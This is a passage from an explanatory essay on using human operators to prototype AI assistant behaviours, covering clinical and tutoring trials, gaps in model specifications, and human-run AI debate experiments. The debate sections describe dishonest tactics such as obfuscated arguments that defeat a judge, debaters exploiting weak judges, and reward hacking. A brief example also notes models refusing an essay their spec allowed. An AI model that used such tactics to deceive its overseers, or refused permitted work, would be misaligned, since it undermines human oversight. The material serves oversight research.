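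The nurse practitioners and physician assistants followed AMIE's rule against giving advice as well as AMIE did, but they asked about fewer warning signs than AMIE and listed the correct diagnosis first less often. The rule may have disrupted the physicians' reasoning, as Vedadi and colleagues suggest, but it can't easily explain the whole gap.

The choice of people matters as much as their working conditions. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an AI system called Doctorina gave the reference diagnosis first more often than each of eight physicians, by 6.7 to 46.7 points. Some of this range is chance, because each comparison used at most 30 cases, but a trial with only one of these physicians could have found either a small lead or a large one.

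### What gives machines the advantage

Machines can outperform operators for several reasons, and a developer can test some of them by giving the operators more help.

- **Speed.** In the GRE maths sessions, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages. Those who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right improved more. These are correlations, but a human tutor who types for a minute before each reply would clearly fit in less practice. Researchers can slow the machine to the operator's pace to find out how much this matters.
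- **Patience.** AMIE asked about more warning signs and wrote much longer notes, which cost it almost nothing. Actors also rated it higher for empathy, perhaps because it kept expressing concern while the clinicians sent short replies. A checklist might help clinicians to ask more of the same questions.
- **Breadth.** HealthBench covers 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, more than any one doctor can master. A team of specialists would be a stronger comparison, though an expensive one.
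- **Consistency.** A program can check every reply against a rule, and a trained model applies the same standard at the end of the day as at the start. Operators could use similar software to check their drafts.

If a checklist or a draft checker lets human operators match the machine, the developer learns that the machine's main advantage was thoroughness. The tool also raises the best performance they can reach.

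### Where people may still lead

Humans may be better than machines at pacing and rapport. When tutors edited LearnLM's messages, 44.3 percent of the changes adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept questioning a student who already had the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5 percent changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

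An expert's edit does not show that the edited message works better. In the AMIE trial, the supervising physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7 percent of cases and better in 6.7 percent. The LearnLM Team did not send a random selection of drafts unedited, so nobody knows whether the tutors' changes helped students learn. The AI GRE tutors in *StudentBench* had no one to correct their pacing, but they still matched human tutors in maths.

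The Boston clinicians' more practical and cheaper plans are better evidence of a human lead, because the raters compared finished plans without labels. But part of this lead may come from information AMIE lacked, since a clinician knows which tests the clinic can do that day and may have met the patient before. With the same information, AMIE might write equally practical plans. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were also better than AMIE at choosing follow-up care in the simulated trial, and human tutors may be better at teaching verbal skills. The AMIE and LearnLM trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should test a current model before assuming any of these leads remain.

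### What a human result is still useful for

Once a model outperforms the human operators, the operators' score no longer indicates how good an assistant could become. It still shows what users would get from a person, which a company needs to know before it replaces its support staff. People also help define success. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that researchers turn the physicians' feedback into grading criteria.

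Comparing people with a model doesn't show whether the behaviour is worth having. The AMIE trial compared three groups that all interviewed patients, so it can't show how much a careful interview improves a patient's care. The LearnLM trial can measure the equivalent benefit of tutoring because some students only got a hint. Chatting with a human tutor raised success on the second attempt by 25.8 points, but on the next unit by only 4.5. The 4.5-point gain matters more to a developer who wants lasting learning, whether or not LearnLM does better than the tutors.

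In the invented trial of clarifying questions, the headroom with skilled operators was 20 points. That is evidence that the questions help, even if a trained assistant later does better than those operators. It also helps to explain the assistant's success, because a model that asks questions may also write longer and clearer advice, which could itself benefit users. If operators who write quite differently also produce a large gain by asking questions, the benefit more probably comes from the questions. A developer who uses a model as the prototype may therefore still want a small human-run condition.

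## What operators reveal about gaps in a written specification

Someone has to write down a behaviour before an operator can perform it. For the assistant that asks about slow home internet, the first draft might tell the operator to ask a clarifying question if the user's message fits more than one cause, and otherwise to give advice. A gap appears when a user writes that their connection is slow, they have an online job interview in ten minutes, and they don't have time for questions. The draft doesn't mention deadlines, but the operator still has to reply.

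A specification gap occurs where the written description of a behaviour gives no answer, or conflicting ones. If the developer doesn't find the gap, someone else will fill it later, and the trained behaviour will depend on choices that nobody wrote down. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on the preferences of language models, cites work by Buyl and colleagues on this problem. When principles conflict or leave a question open, the people who rank a model's answers and the algorithms that learn from the rankings have a lot of discretion.

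### Logging the gaps

A developer can use operators to find gaps before training:

1. Several operators learn the same text and practise until they can apply it to clear cases.
2. During a session, the operator follows the text as well as possible and presses a key whenever it gives no answer or conflicting ones.
3. Afterwards, the operator notes which sentence, if any, they relied on at each marked moment. The developer adds the sessions that ended badly, even if the operator marked nothing.
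4. Two other operators read the same conversation up to that moment and independently write down what they would have done and why.
5. The developer revises the text and tries it with new operators and new users.

New operators help reveal gaps in a written specification because experienced operators share rules that are not in it. In the robot vacuum study, anyone who had read the operator's sticky note would have accepted the word "move", but a model trained on the original script would not have learned to accept it.

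The key press records only the gaps that operators notice. Operators fill many others with common sense, without realising that the specification doesn't cover them. To find these, the developer can pick unmarked turns at random and ask the operator which sentence in the specification justified each one.

### Missing rules, wrong rules and unskilled operators

A bad result can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

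| Cause | Example | What other trained operators do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is missing | A user has ten minutes and refuses to answer questions | Some ask anyway and others give advice | Add a rule |
| The rule is wrong | The text says to have every user restart the router first, and a user loses an important call | They all follow the rule, with the same result | Change the rule |
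| The operator lacks skill | The text says to ask a question that separates the likely causes, and the operator asks what colour the router is | They ask more useful questions | Train the operator |

Differences between operators make a human ceiling harder to estimate, but they help developers find gaps in the specification. If trained operators make different choices and cite different sentences, the problem is probably in the specification. If only one operator differs, the developer can show that person the case again with no time limit and a technician's notes. If the operator then makes the same choice as the others, they probably lacked time or knowledge the first time, and the rule can stay.

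Agreement between operators is weaker evidence about a specification than disagreement, because operators can agree even where the text gives no answer. Suppose the text doesn't say what to do, but common sense leads each operator to ask a question 80 percent of the time. Three operators choosing independently will all do the same thing in 52 percent of such cases (0.8³ + 0.2³), so about half of these gaps would go unnoticed. Five operators would still agree in 33 percent of cases. Operators from the same support team with the same habits would agree even more often.

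Operators can also disagree harmlessly, by asking two different questions that work equally well. A developer could get perfect agreement with a rule to ask everyone a question, but in the earlier example this would bother the 40 people in every hundred whose problem was already clear. So a revised rule should improve results for users as well as make operators more consistent.

### An operator who followed an algorithm

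Maulsby's *The Turvy Experience* describes a 1990 study with unusually strict rules for the operator. Turvy was an imaginary agent that learned editing tasks from demonstrations and spoken hints. For example, a user might copy an author's surname from a bibliography entry into a new heading, and Turvy would then try the next entry. Turvy had no knowledge of books or names, so it could learn to look for the word before the first colon, but not for "the author's surname".

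To keep the operator within these limits, Maulsby worked through each of the six tasks beforehand using only the patterns Turvy could learn, and scripted Turvy's responses. The bibliography contained traps that would make Turvy fail and start a discussion with the user. The operator needed to improvise only when a user gave an unexpected hint, taught in an unusual way or made a mistake.

After a trial run with one of the researchers, four people took part in a pilot and eight in the main experiment. Most of the changes concerned how Turvy and its users communicated:

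| Original design | What happened | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Users give commands through menus and the keyboard | The researcher in the trial run misunderstood the menu commands | Users speak in their own words |
| Turvy asks general questions, such as what is important here | Users were confused | Turvy describes its actions, asks about the particular case and proposes a guess |
| Turvy points at a relevant item, such as the colon after a surname | Users thought it was about to copy the colon | Turvy describes the item instead of pointing |

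Turvy got the best answers by guessing. When it proposed a guess, users almost always replied with the correct feature, even if Turvy had guessed wrong. The guess may have shown them what kind of answer Turvy needed. Similarly, an assistant helping with slow internet might get a more useful reply by asking "Is it only slow in the evening?" than "Can you tell me more?"

The rule that called for vague questions was wrong, and the problem was visible because the operator followed it. An operator free to rephrase every question might have helped the users without anyone noticing that the design was poor. Even in the main experiment, Turvy reworded questions that upset people. Such changes belong in the log because each one corrects the specification.

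The algorithm did not remove the operator's influence entirely. Maulsby reports several operator errors and warns that operators may use more intelligence than they realise, which would make the results too optimistic. The operator also sometimes made Turvy more stupid than its algorithm required, to learn more about how people describe text, so some of the users' difficulties were artificial.

### When to offer help

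Turvy offered to take over when it saw a user repeat an action. An assistant has a harder decision when it doesn't know what the user is trying to do. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how Microsoft researchers studied this problem in the 1990s, in work that led to the Office Assistant in Office 97. People with different levels of skill worked on assigned tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The experts did not know the tasks, and the users believed that an experimental help system was guessing what they needed.

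Horvitz and colleagues report that experts could identify users' goals, but were typically uncertain about them and about which help would be useful. Sometimes an expert suddenly recognised the goal after a period of confusion. The paper does not report how often the experts guessed correctly.

Wrong advice did more harm than the word "experimental" might suggest. Users read it carefully, often took it seriously, and began trying the features it mentioned. The expert then saw them using those features, took this as proof that the guess was right, and sent more advice on the same features. A developer who counted how often users followed the advice would have recorded these episodes as successes.

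With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and made it conditional, starting with "if you are trying to...". The conditional wording makes it easier for a user to dismiss a wrong guess. Each of these three habits could become a rule in a specification.

The studies also produced a list of signs that someone may need help, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, or pausing after a burst of activity. An expert can recognise a pause without defining it, but Horvitz and colleagues had to specify how long it lasted before software could use it, and to allow for users who had paused because they were distracted. An instruction such as "Offer help when the user seems stuck" may be clear enough for an operator but leave the developer to work out most of the details.

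The product left out some of what the researchers had developed. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes a prototype that estimated how likely the user was to want help, and interrupted only above a threshold the user could adjust. If the user ignored the advice, its window closed with a short apology. The Office team instead used fairly simple rules to decide when the assistant should volunteer tips, which the researchers worried would distract people.

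In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) distinguish help with carrying out a decision (such as writing the formula for a statistical model) from help with planning (such as considering which model to use). They observed how 13 analysts responded to planning suggestions in a Wizard-of-Oz study, and found that whether a suggestion helped depended on subtle features of the context.

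Gu and colleagues point out that analysts can benefit from planning help even while carrying out a decision, if they don't know that a plausible alternative exists. A rule that offers this help only while the analyst is planning would miss these cases. Their study adds other conditions that a specification should cover, including how abstract the help should be, who should take the initiative, and whether the assistant and the analyst have the same goal.

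### Questions that prompt reflection

Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, tested agents that encourage designers to think about their own decisions. Twenty people with mechanical engineering backgrounds used AI design software to make a bracket for a ship's engine. They had to tell the software which forces the bracket must withstand and where to leave room for bolts. Each group of five had a different kind of support:

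| Support | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| An agent that only asked questions | 4.0 |
| An agent that suggested planning and sketching, and answered questions | 3.2 |
| Experts who chose their own way of helping | 3.4 |
| None | 1.0 |

A researcher played the first two agents, and experts from Autodesk, which makes the software, played the third. The difference for all three kinds of support together is about 2.5 points, which is large given that every unsupported designer scored 1, but the groups are too small to rank the three kinds.

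The transcripts are more useful for writing a specification. The agent's questions worked especially well when they made designers imagine the real bracket. One designer had set up the forces backwards and corrected them after the agent asked which side held the engine's weight. Later, when the settings were right, the agent asked the same designer what would happen if the forces were wrong, and the designer changed them for the worse. A rule to encourage reflection needs to cover what the agent should do when the user is already correct.

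Another designer had applied a force to a part that was also fixed in place, which cancelled the force's effect. When the question-only agent asked about the reason, the designer explained the mistaken assumption and became more committed to it. The agent could not say what was wrong. Adding a rule that the agent should state the error if a question fails might not solve the problem, because the planning agent did point out errors directly and two designers still failed to correct theirs. The developer can see from the log that the original rule was inadequate, but would have to test the replacement.

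The Autodesk experts worked without detailed guidelines, so their sessions could reveal rules the researchers had not thought of. Some experts held back a message when the designer had moved on to another part of the task, then raised the subject at a better moment. The guidelines for the other two agents let the operator decide when to speak. A developer could turn the experts' habit into a written rule and test it with less experienced operators.

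Sometimes operators discover that a whole function is missing. In *From Chaos to Innovation* (Johnson, Becker and colleagues, 2026), researchers played a wellness assistant called Nova for nine families over four weeks. Both parents wrote in the same chat, often at once. In 20 minutes, one family moved between looking for a house, planning a holiday and potty training. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the product would have to organise conversations by topic, and the team developed technology for this. The study itself probably caused some of the confusion, because the researchers did not allow threaded replies. They wanted to imitate the chat programs of the time and avoid missing requests.

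### Conflicts in model specifications

AI companies now publish long documents describing how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in an earlier version of the Model Spec with a method much like the comparison of operators, except that language models gave the answers.

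They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address the company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and another step scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. For each request,

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

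Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the models' scores was 1.5 or more. A standard deviation can't be more than half the range of the scores, so at least two models must then be 3 or more points apart.

Three models judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and unclear cases counted as failures. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1 percent of requests where they disagreed strongly. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding parts of the spec that may be impossible to satisfy.

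It is far from proof, however. In the same high-disagreement sample, all five models passed on 17.9 percent of requests, and on 77 percent some passed and others failed. If even one model passed, then according to the judges the text allowed an acceptable answer. Many of these mixed results may reflect an operator's lack of skill more than a missing rule.

The examples show how to read the different patterns:

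| OpenAI models' answers | Example | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They differ and all fail | On charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stresses fairness and another stresses the market | The text does not make clear what an objective answer would be |
| They differ and all pass | All refuse to explain how to build a gun for self-defence, but only some suggest safer options | The text does not say how helpful a refusal should be |
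| They agree and all fail | All refuse to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the text says to present any point of view | Two principles conflict, or training did not teach the models to follow the text |

A search for disagreement alone would miss the vaccine essay. Models from one company share much of their training, so they can agree for reasons unrelated to the text, as can operators from one support team.

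The judges also had trouble with the text. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of answers. A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Their disagreement shows that the specification leaves unclear whether an omission can break a rule about accuracy.

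Models can search for such cases far more cheaply than people can. But in this test, models wrote the requests and no user received the answers. The test could therefore find unclear text, but not rules that everyone can follow and that leave users worse off, as Turvy's vague questions did.

### Specifications that rely on judgement

OpenAI has since changed its approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, says models should be able to use good judgement where instructions don't explicitly address a situation. The revised text starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of its detailed style guidance, updated the rules for conflicting instructions,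 and added a section on using context.

In a text like this, the lack of a specific rule may be deliberate, so the developer has to decide which differences between operators are acceptable. It hardly matters if two operators phrase a question differently, but it may matter a great deal if one sends a user's angry email at once and the other first asks whether the user is sure. The new Model Spec discusses this example. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model can help a user reflect "when appropriate", but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Two conscientious operators could easily disagree about when helping a user reflect is appropriate.

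Examples can narrow such differences. But Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. An operator's log is a good source of better examples because it contains cases where a trained person was unsure.

A finished model's failure reveals less about gaps in the specification than an operator's does. If a model handles the angry email badly, the specification may have a gap, or the model may not have learned a clear rule. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. An operator can at least explain which sentence they were trying to follow.

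### Three gaps in a draft about giving advice

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a short text for documents like the Model Spec, and the procedure could be tried on it. Forethought describes the text as a tentative result of a few days' work. The author compared ideal answers with those of existing assistants but did not test the text with operators or users.

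Here are three places where two careful operators could act differently:

| Situation | One operator | Another operator |
|---|---|---|
| A product manager at a bank wants a change and asks for career options. The text says to ask clarifying questions often, but to give a recommendation if there is "enough context". | Lists some options, since the user asked for them | First asks why the user wants to leave |
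| An executive has to divide computing power between teams in a meeting that is about to start. The text favours questioning the process when the stakes are high, but not if this would frustrate the user. | Suggests postponing the decision | Helps the executive decide now |
| A senator's aide wants to know which bills could pass and would be popular. A pandemic preparedness bill is neither, but could save many lives. The text favours raising important considerations, but not if the user might find them preachy. | Mentions the bill separately | Leaves it out |

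Forethought's sample answers fill some of the gaps in the text. In them, the assistant gives the product manager a list of options and then asks why they want a change. It first asks the executive about the process, then makes a recommendation once the executive explains that there is no time to change it. It mentions the pandemic bill to the aide in a clearly separate remark. A developer could give one group of operators the text with the sample answers and another group the text alone. If only the first group acts consistently, the samples are an essential part of the specification.

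The career question might need only a more exact rule. "Enough context" could mean that no likely answer to a further question would change the recommendation. An operator could also apply this rule to slow internet, and would not need to ask about the cause if every likely cause had the same remedy. A second group of operators would show whether people can apply the new wording, and users' results would show whether it is better.

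The executive's case is harder because the text contains two tests that can conflict. Operators should not question the decision process if they expect this to frustrate the user, but they should consider whether the user would be grateful "either now or in hindsight". A user might be annoyed today and grateful next month. More precise wording can't settle which reaction should count for more, and operators can only guess how users will feel later.

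The developer could find out by having operators draft a challenge to the decision process in every suitable session and having software send it in a randomly chosen half of those sessions. Users would rate the advice the same day and again a month later, when they know more about how the decision turned out. If users who received the challenge are less satisfied than the others at first but more satisfied after a month, the instruction to avoid frustrating users is probably wrong. If they are less satisfied both times, the developer has a reason to keep the instruction.

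## Testing AI debate with people in the machine's role

Operators can also stand in for the models in a training method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. If the people rating a model can't tell whether its answers are right, training rewards answers that merely sound right. In a debate, two models take turns making short arguments, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

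*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The Alaska model objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska model has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge has heard only one of many possible exchanges, but a good debater for Alaska would have raised a stronger objection if there were one, so its failure to do so is evidence that Bali is the better choice overall.

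Debate works only if the most convincing argument is usually a true one, so lying must be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and flaws. A careful judge could reach conclusions they would never have reached alone, but a biased one might reward a model for exploiting the bias.

### Replacing both models with people

No model could hold such a debate in ordinary language in 2019. Irving and Askell proposed having people play both models, which they called a variant of the Wizard-of-Oz technique without the secrecy. The experiment would show whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge.

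The task must have a right answer that the researchers know and the judge does not. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge still needs some facts to check. The full argument must also be too long to fit into the debate, or one debater could write out a proof.

In one of the informal trials Irving and Askell describe, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew to show where things were, and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas, until a single pixel could settle the matter. But the judge could also catch the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details quickly. A model might not, so a trial that allowed this trick would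 make debate look safer than it is.

In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the expert who was lying. The honest expert had not noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

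Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report a longer series of human debates at OpenAI, mainly about physics questions with counterintuitive answers. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. When the dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid questions and steer away from weak points | Each side lists separate claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
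| Make true claims that are misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a vague phrase, then choose whichever meaning is convenient | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later rounds |

Nobody can copy a person, so in human debates a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds could answer instead.

These rules did not stop what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A simplified version of one of their examples concerns a number hundreds of digits long, which is the product of two primes. The honest debater knows that it isn't prime, because a reliable test can show this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater has to argue that it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into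 two ranges and claims:

1. There is no factor in the lower range.
2. There is no factor in the upper range.

The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but can't tell which one without factoring the number, and that may be impossible in practice. The dishonest debater can split each range in two, and repeat this as often as necessary. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. Even if the judge could check a claim, a randomly chosen one would be true 99.9 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of finding the false one, the judge would need to check about 920.

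The honest debater's proof that the test is reliable also has many steps, and the dishonest debater can insist that one of them must be wrong. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked so far is correct, while one debater trusts the argument and the other says it contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But a similar method works for other subjects. To defend a false answer F, the dishonest debater picks a related statement A that neither side can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody can say which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which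 halves the chance that any particular claim is the false one.

Barnes and Christiano believe that such arguments are possible for every physics question they studied. Banning long arguments would not help, because honest ones can be just as long. Two of their honest arguments had around 30 steps when less than half complete. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument is suspicious, but can't easily prove this to a layperson.

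The researchers who found this loophole had no solution. The trick takes little computation, but the UK's AI Security Institute says it can force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed new rules to limit the damage, though their work is theoretical. Finding the loophole is probably the best result of the human-run debates so far, because it happened before anyone had trained a model that could exploit it.

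### Short debates and longer ones

Barnes and Christiano were looking for faults, so they did not measure how often debate helps. Two groups of experiments did measure this, using questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to questions about a story, supporting their arguments with quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone and 73.3 percent when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further, which was 71.7 percent.

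The writers had not responded to one another, so the researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This still did not help. A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result at New York University:

| | Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Michael and colleagues |
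|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 10 freelance writers, rebutting existing arguments | 19 people, 12 of them from the university debate team |
| Judges | 16 freelancers, the better half of a pilot group | The same 19 people |
| What the judge could read | The whole story, for up to five minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Length | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average |
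| Questions from the judge | No | Yes |
| Correct without debate | 74.8% (story and quotations) | 74% (single adviser) |
| Correct with debate | 72.2% | 84% |

The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge did not know which. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of ordinary training with human ratings, in which one model tries to convince one person.

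They suggest several reasons for the difference. Their debaters could always face another round, so a false claim was risky, whereas Parrish's writers never had to defend their rebuttals. Their judges could also ask about anything that confused them. Parrish's judges could skim the story and ignore the arguments, and 21 of the 91 workers surveyed after the first experiment said they had.

Debating skill may also have mattered, since most of the New York debaters had debated competitively. But Parrish's team rated the writers' arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing is not an obvious explanation. Because so much changed between the two experiments, we can't tell from them alone which change made debate work.

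The 10-point advantage in New York is also less certain than it looks. The difference is significant (p = 0.04) if the 250 sessions are treated as independent, but the same few people took part in many of them. The single-adviser sessions started months after the debates, when some participants had more practice at lying and judging.

A third of the wrong verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Researchers could easily fix this by requiring one more round.

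### Experts as the answer key

In these debates, people who had read the story played the machine. A related design called sandwiching uses a real model, and experts only supply the reference answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but performs less reliably than experts. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Clinicians then grade the result.

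Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions, or questions about a story they had no time to finish, while chatting with an unreliable model. They did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone and up to 36 points better than they did unaided. Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. One of those excluded scored 89 percent on the story questions, compared with 49 percent for the other four. Excluding them makes sense for a study of people who know less than the model, but the results don't apply to everyone who might supervise a model.

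Sandwiching can show whether people can supervise an existing model, but not what will happen with a more persuasive one, which the human debaters were supposed to represent.

### What happened with AI debaters

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate in front of human judges. The judges were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when GPT-4 was a single adviser, so a test with GPT-4 alone would have shown no benefit from debate. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. As a dishonest adviser, it fooled the judge in 13 percent of sessions, whereas people did so in 40 percent. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled models to make debate more helpful to judges and a single adviser more misleading.

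Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, soon tested this on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters, writing 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges who could not see the story were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with a single adviser and 60 percent with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. The human debaters' results had therefore been a better guide to the next models than GPT-4's results were.

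Khan's results also help to explain the earlier disagreement. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a transcript of three rounds, so interaction was probably not what made the New York debates work. Hiding the story from the judges may have mattered more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies with AI judges found that, when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate helped only if they were better than the judge at recognising the right answer.

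Carro and colleagues tested human judges in debates without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Michael's judges had started with no strong opinion, which his team named as a limitation.

| Correct answers by human judges | Before | After |
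|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was significant, but 57.6 percent is far below Khan's 88 percent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 68 percent, so these judges may have done no better than guessing. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final answers could also be due to chance. From the human trials, a developer could have correctly predicted that debate would help more than a single adviser, but would have been far too optimistic to expect the same accuracy outside short stories.

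Among AI judges with no imposed starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite significant.

Researchers have also begun to use debate for its original purpose, training models. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate were less likely to earn rewards by cheating than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four supervision methods at a fixed gap in ability, but all four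 worked less well as the supervised model became stronger.

### How closely human debaters resemble trained models

Human debaters are useful stand-ins only if they argue roughly as a trained model would. Skill has been the easiest part to match. The New York debaters were better than GPT-4 and seem to have been about as good as the AI debaters a few months later, although the judges and questions differed. But in 46 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Two people can also differ in ability, unlike two copies of one model, so the better debater may win with the worse answer.

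Human dishonesty is harder to interpret. Irving and Askell worried that people would lie badly, through reluctance or lack of practice, so that honesty would win for reasons that don't apply to a model. They also warned that liars might give themselves away by taking longer to reply. Michael and colleagues removed that clue by showing the judge both replies at once. Their dishonest advisers succeeded in 40 percent of sessions, which suggests that the participants could lie quite well.

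Today's AI debaters may have the opposite problem, because developers train them to be honest. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to an assigned position, since they might otherwise have started to agree. Khan and colleagues note that their results may not hold for deceptive models. A test with a well-behaved model could therefore miss a strategy that a human liar would find.

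The largest difference between human debaters and a model in training is probably persistence. Training repeats whatever wins, for as long as the developer can afford to run it. If a debater stumbles on a trick for fooling judges once in every 1,000 debates, the trick would have only a 14 percent chance of appearing in the 154 human debates in New York (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁴). In a training run of 100,000 debates, it would appear about 100 times, and each win would make the model more likely to use it again.

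A human-run debate is more informative when someone finds a dishonest strategy that wins than when nobody does. A trained model might find the same strategy, so the rules need changing. If nobody finds one, such a strategy may still exist. Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with tangled arguments, but their debaters could quote from a short story, which makes many claims easy to check. Barnes and Christiano's debaters had no such text and were trying to break the rules. To search for these strategies, a developer should hire the people who are most inventive at arguing dishonestly and pay them for winning.

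The recent training experiments also used AI judges instead of human ones. Irving and Askell kept a human judge because they expected models to improve while people stayed much the same, but they thought training might require millions of human judgements. Results from human judges may not apply to AI judges, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the same kind of debate in opposite ways. People can still play the debaters in front of an AI judge, and Michael and colleagues suggest having them do so during training to look for the judge's weaknesses.

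## Deciding whether a behaviour is worth training

A developer learns from a human-run trial how much a behaviour can help users. To decide whether to train it, they also have to estimate what that help is worth and what training would cost:

expected gain = (chance that training succeeds × headroom × surviving share × number of uses × value per unit) − training cost − harm to other behaviours

Here is the calculation for the assistant that asks about slow home internet:

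| Term | Invented value | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | 20 more problems solved per 100 | Human-run trial |
| Surviving share | 0.5 | Similar behaviours that developers have already automated |
| Number of uses | 5 million conversations | Records of what users ask |
| Value per unit | $5 per extra problem solved | Cost of the support call it saves |
| Chance that training succeeds | 0.8 | Results of past training attempts |
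| Training cost | $800,000 | Budget for data, computing and staff |
| Harm to other behaviours | $200,000 | Repeating tests of everything else the assistant does |

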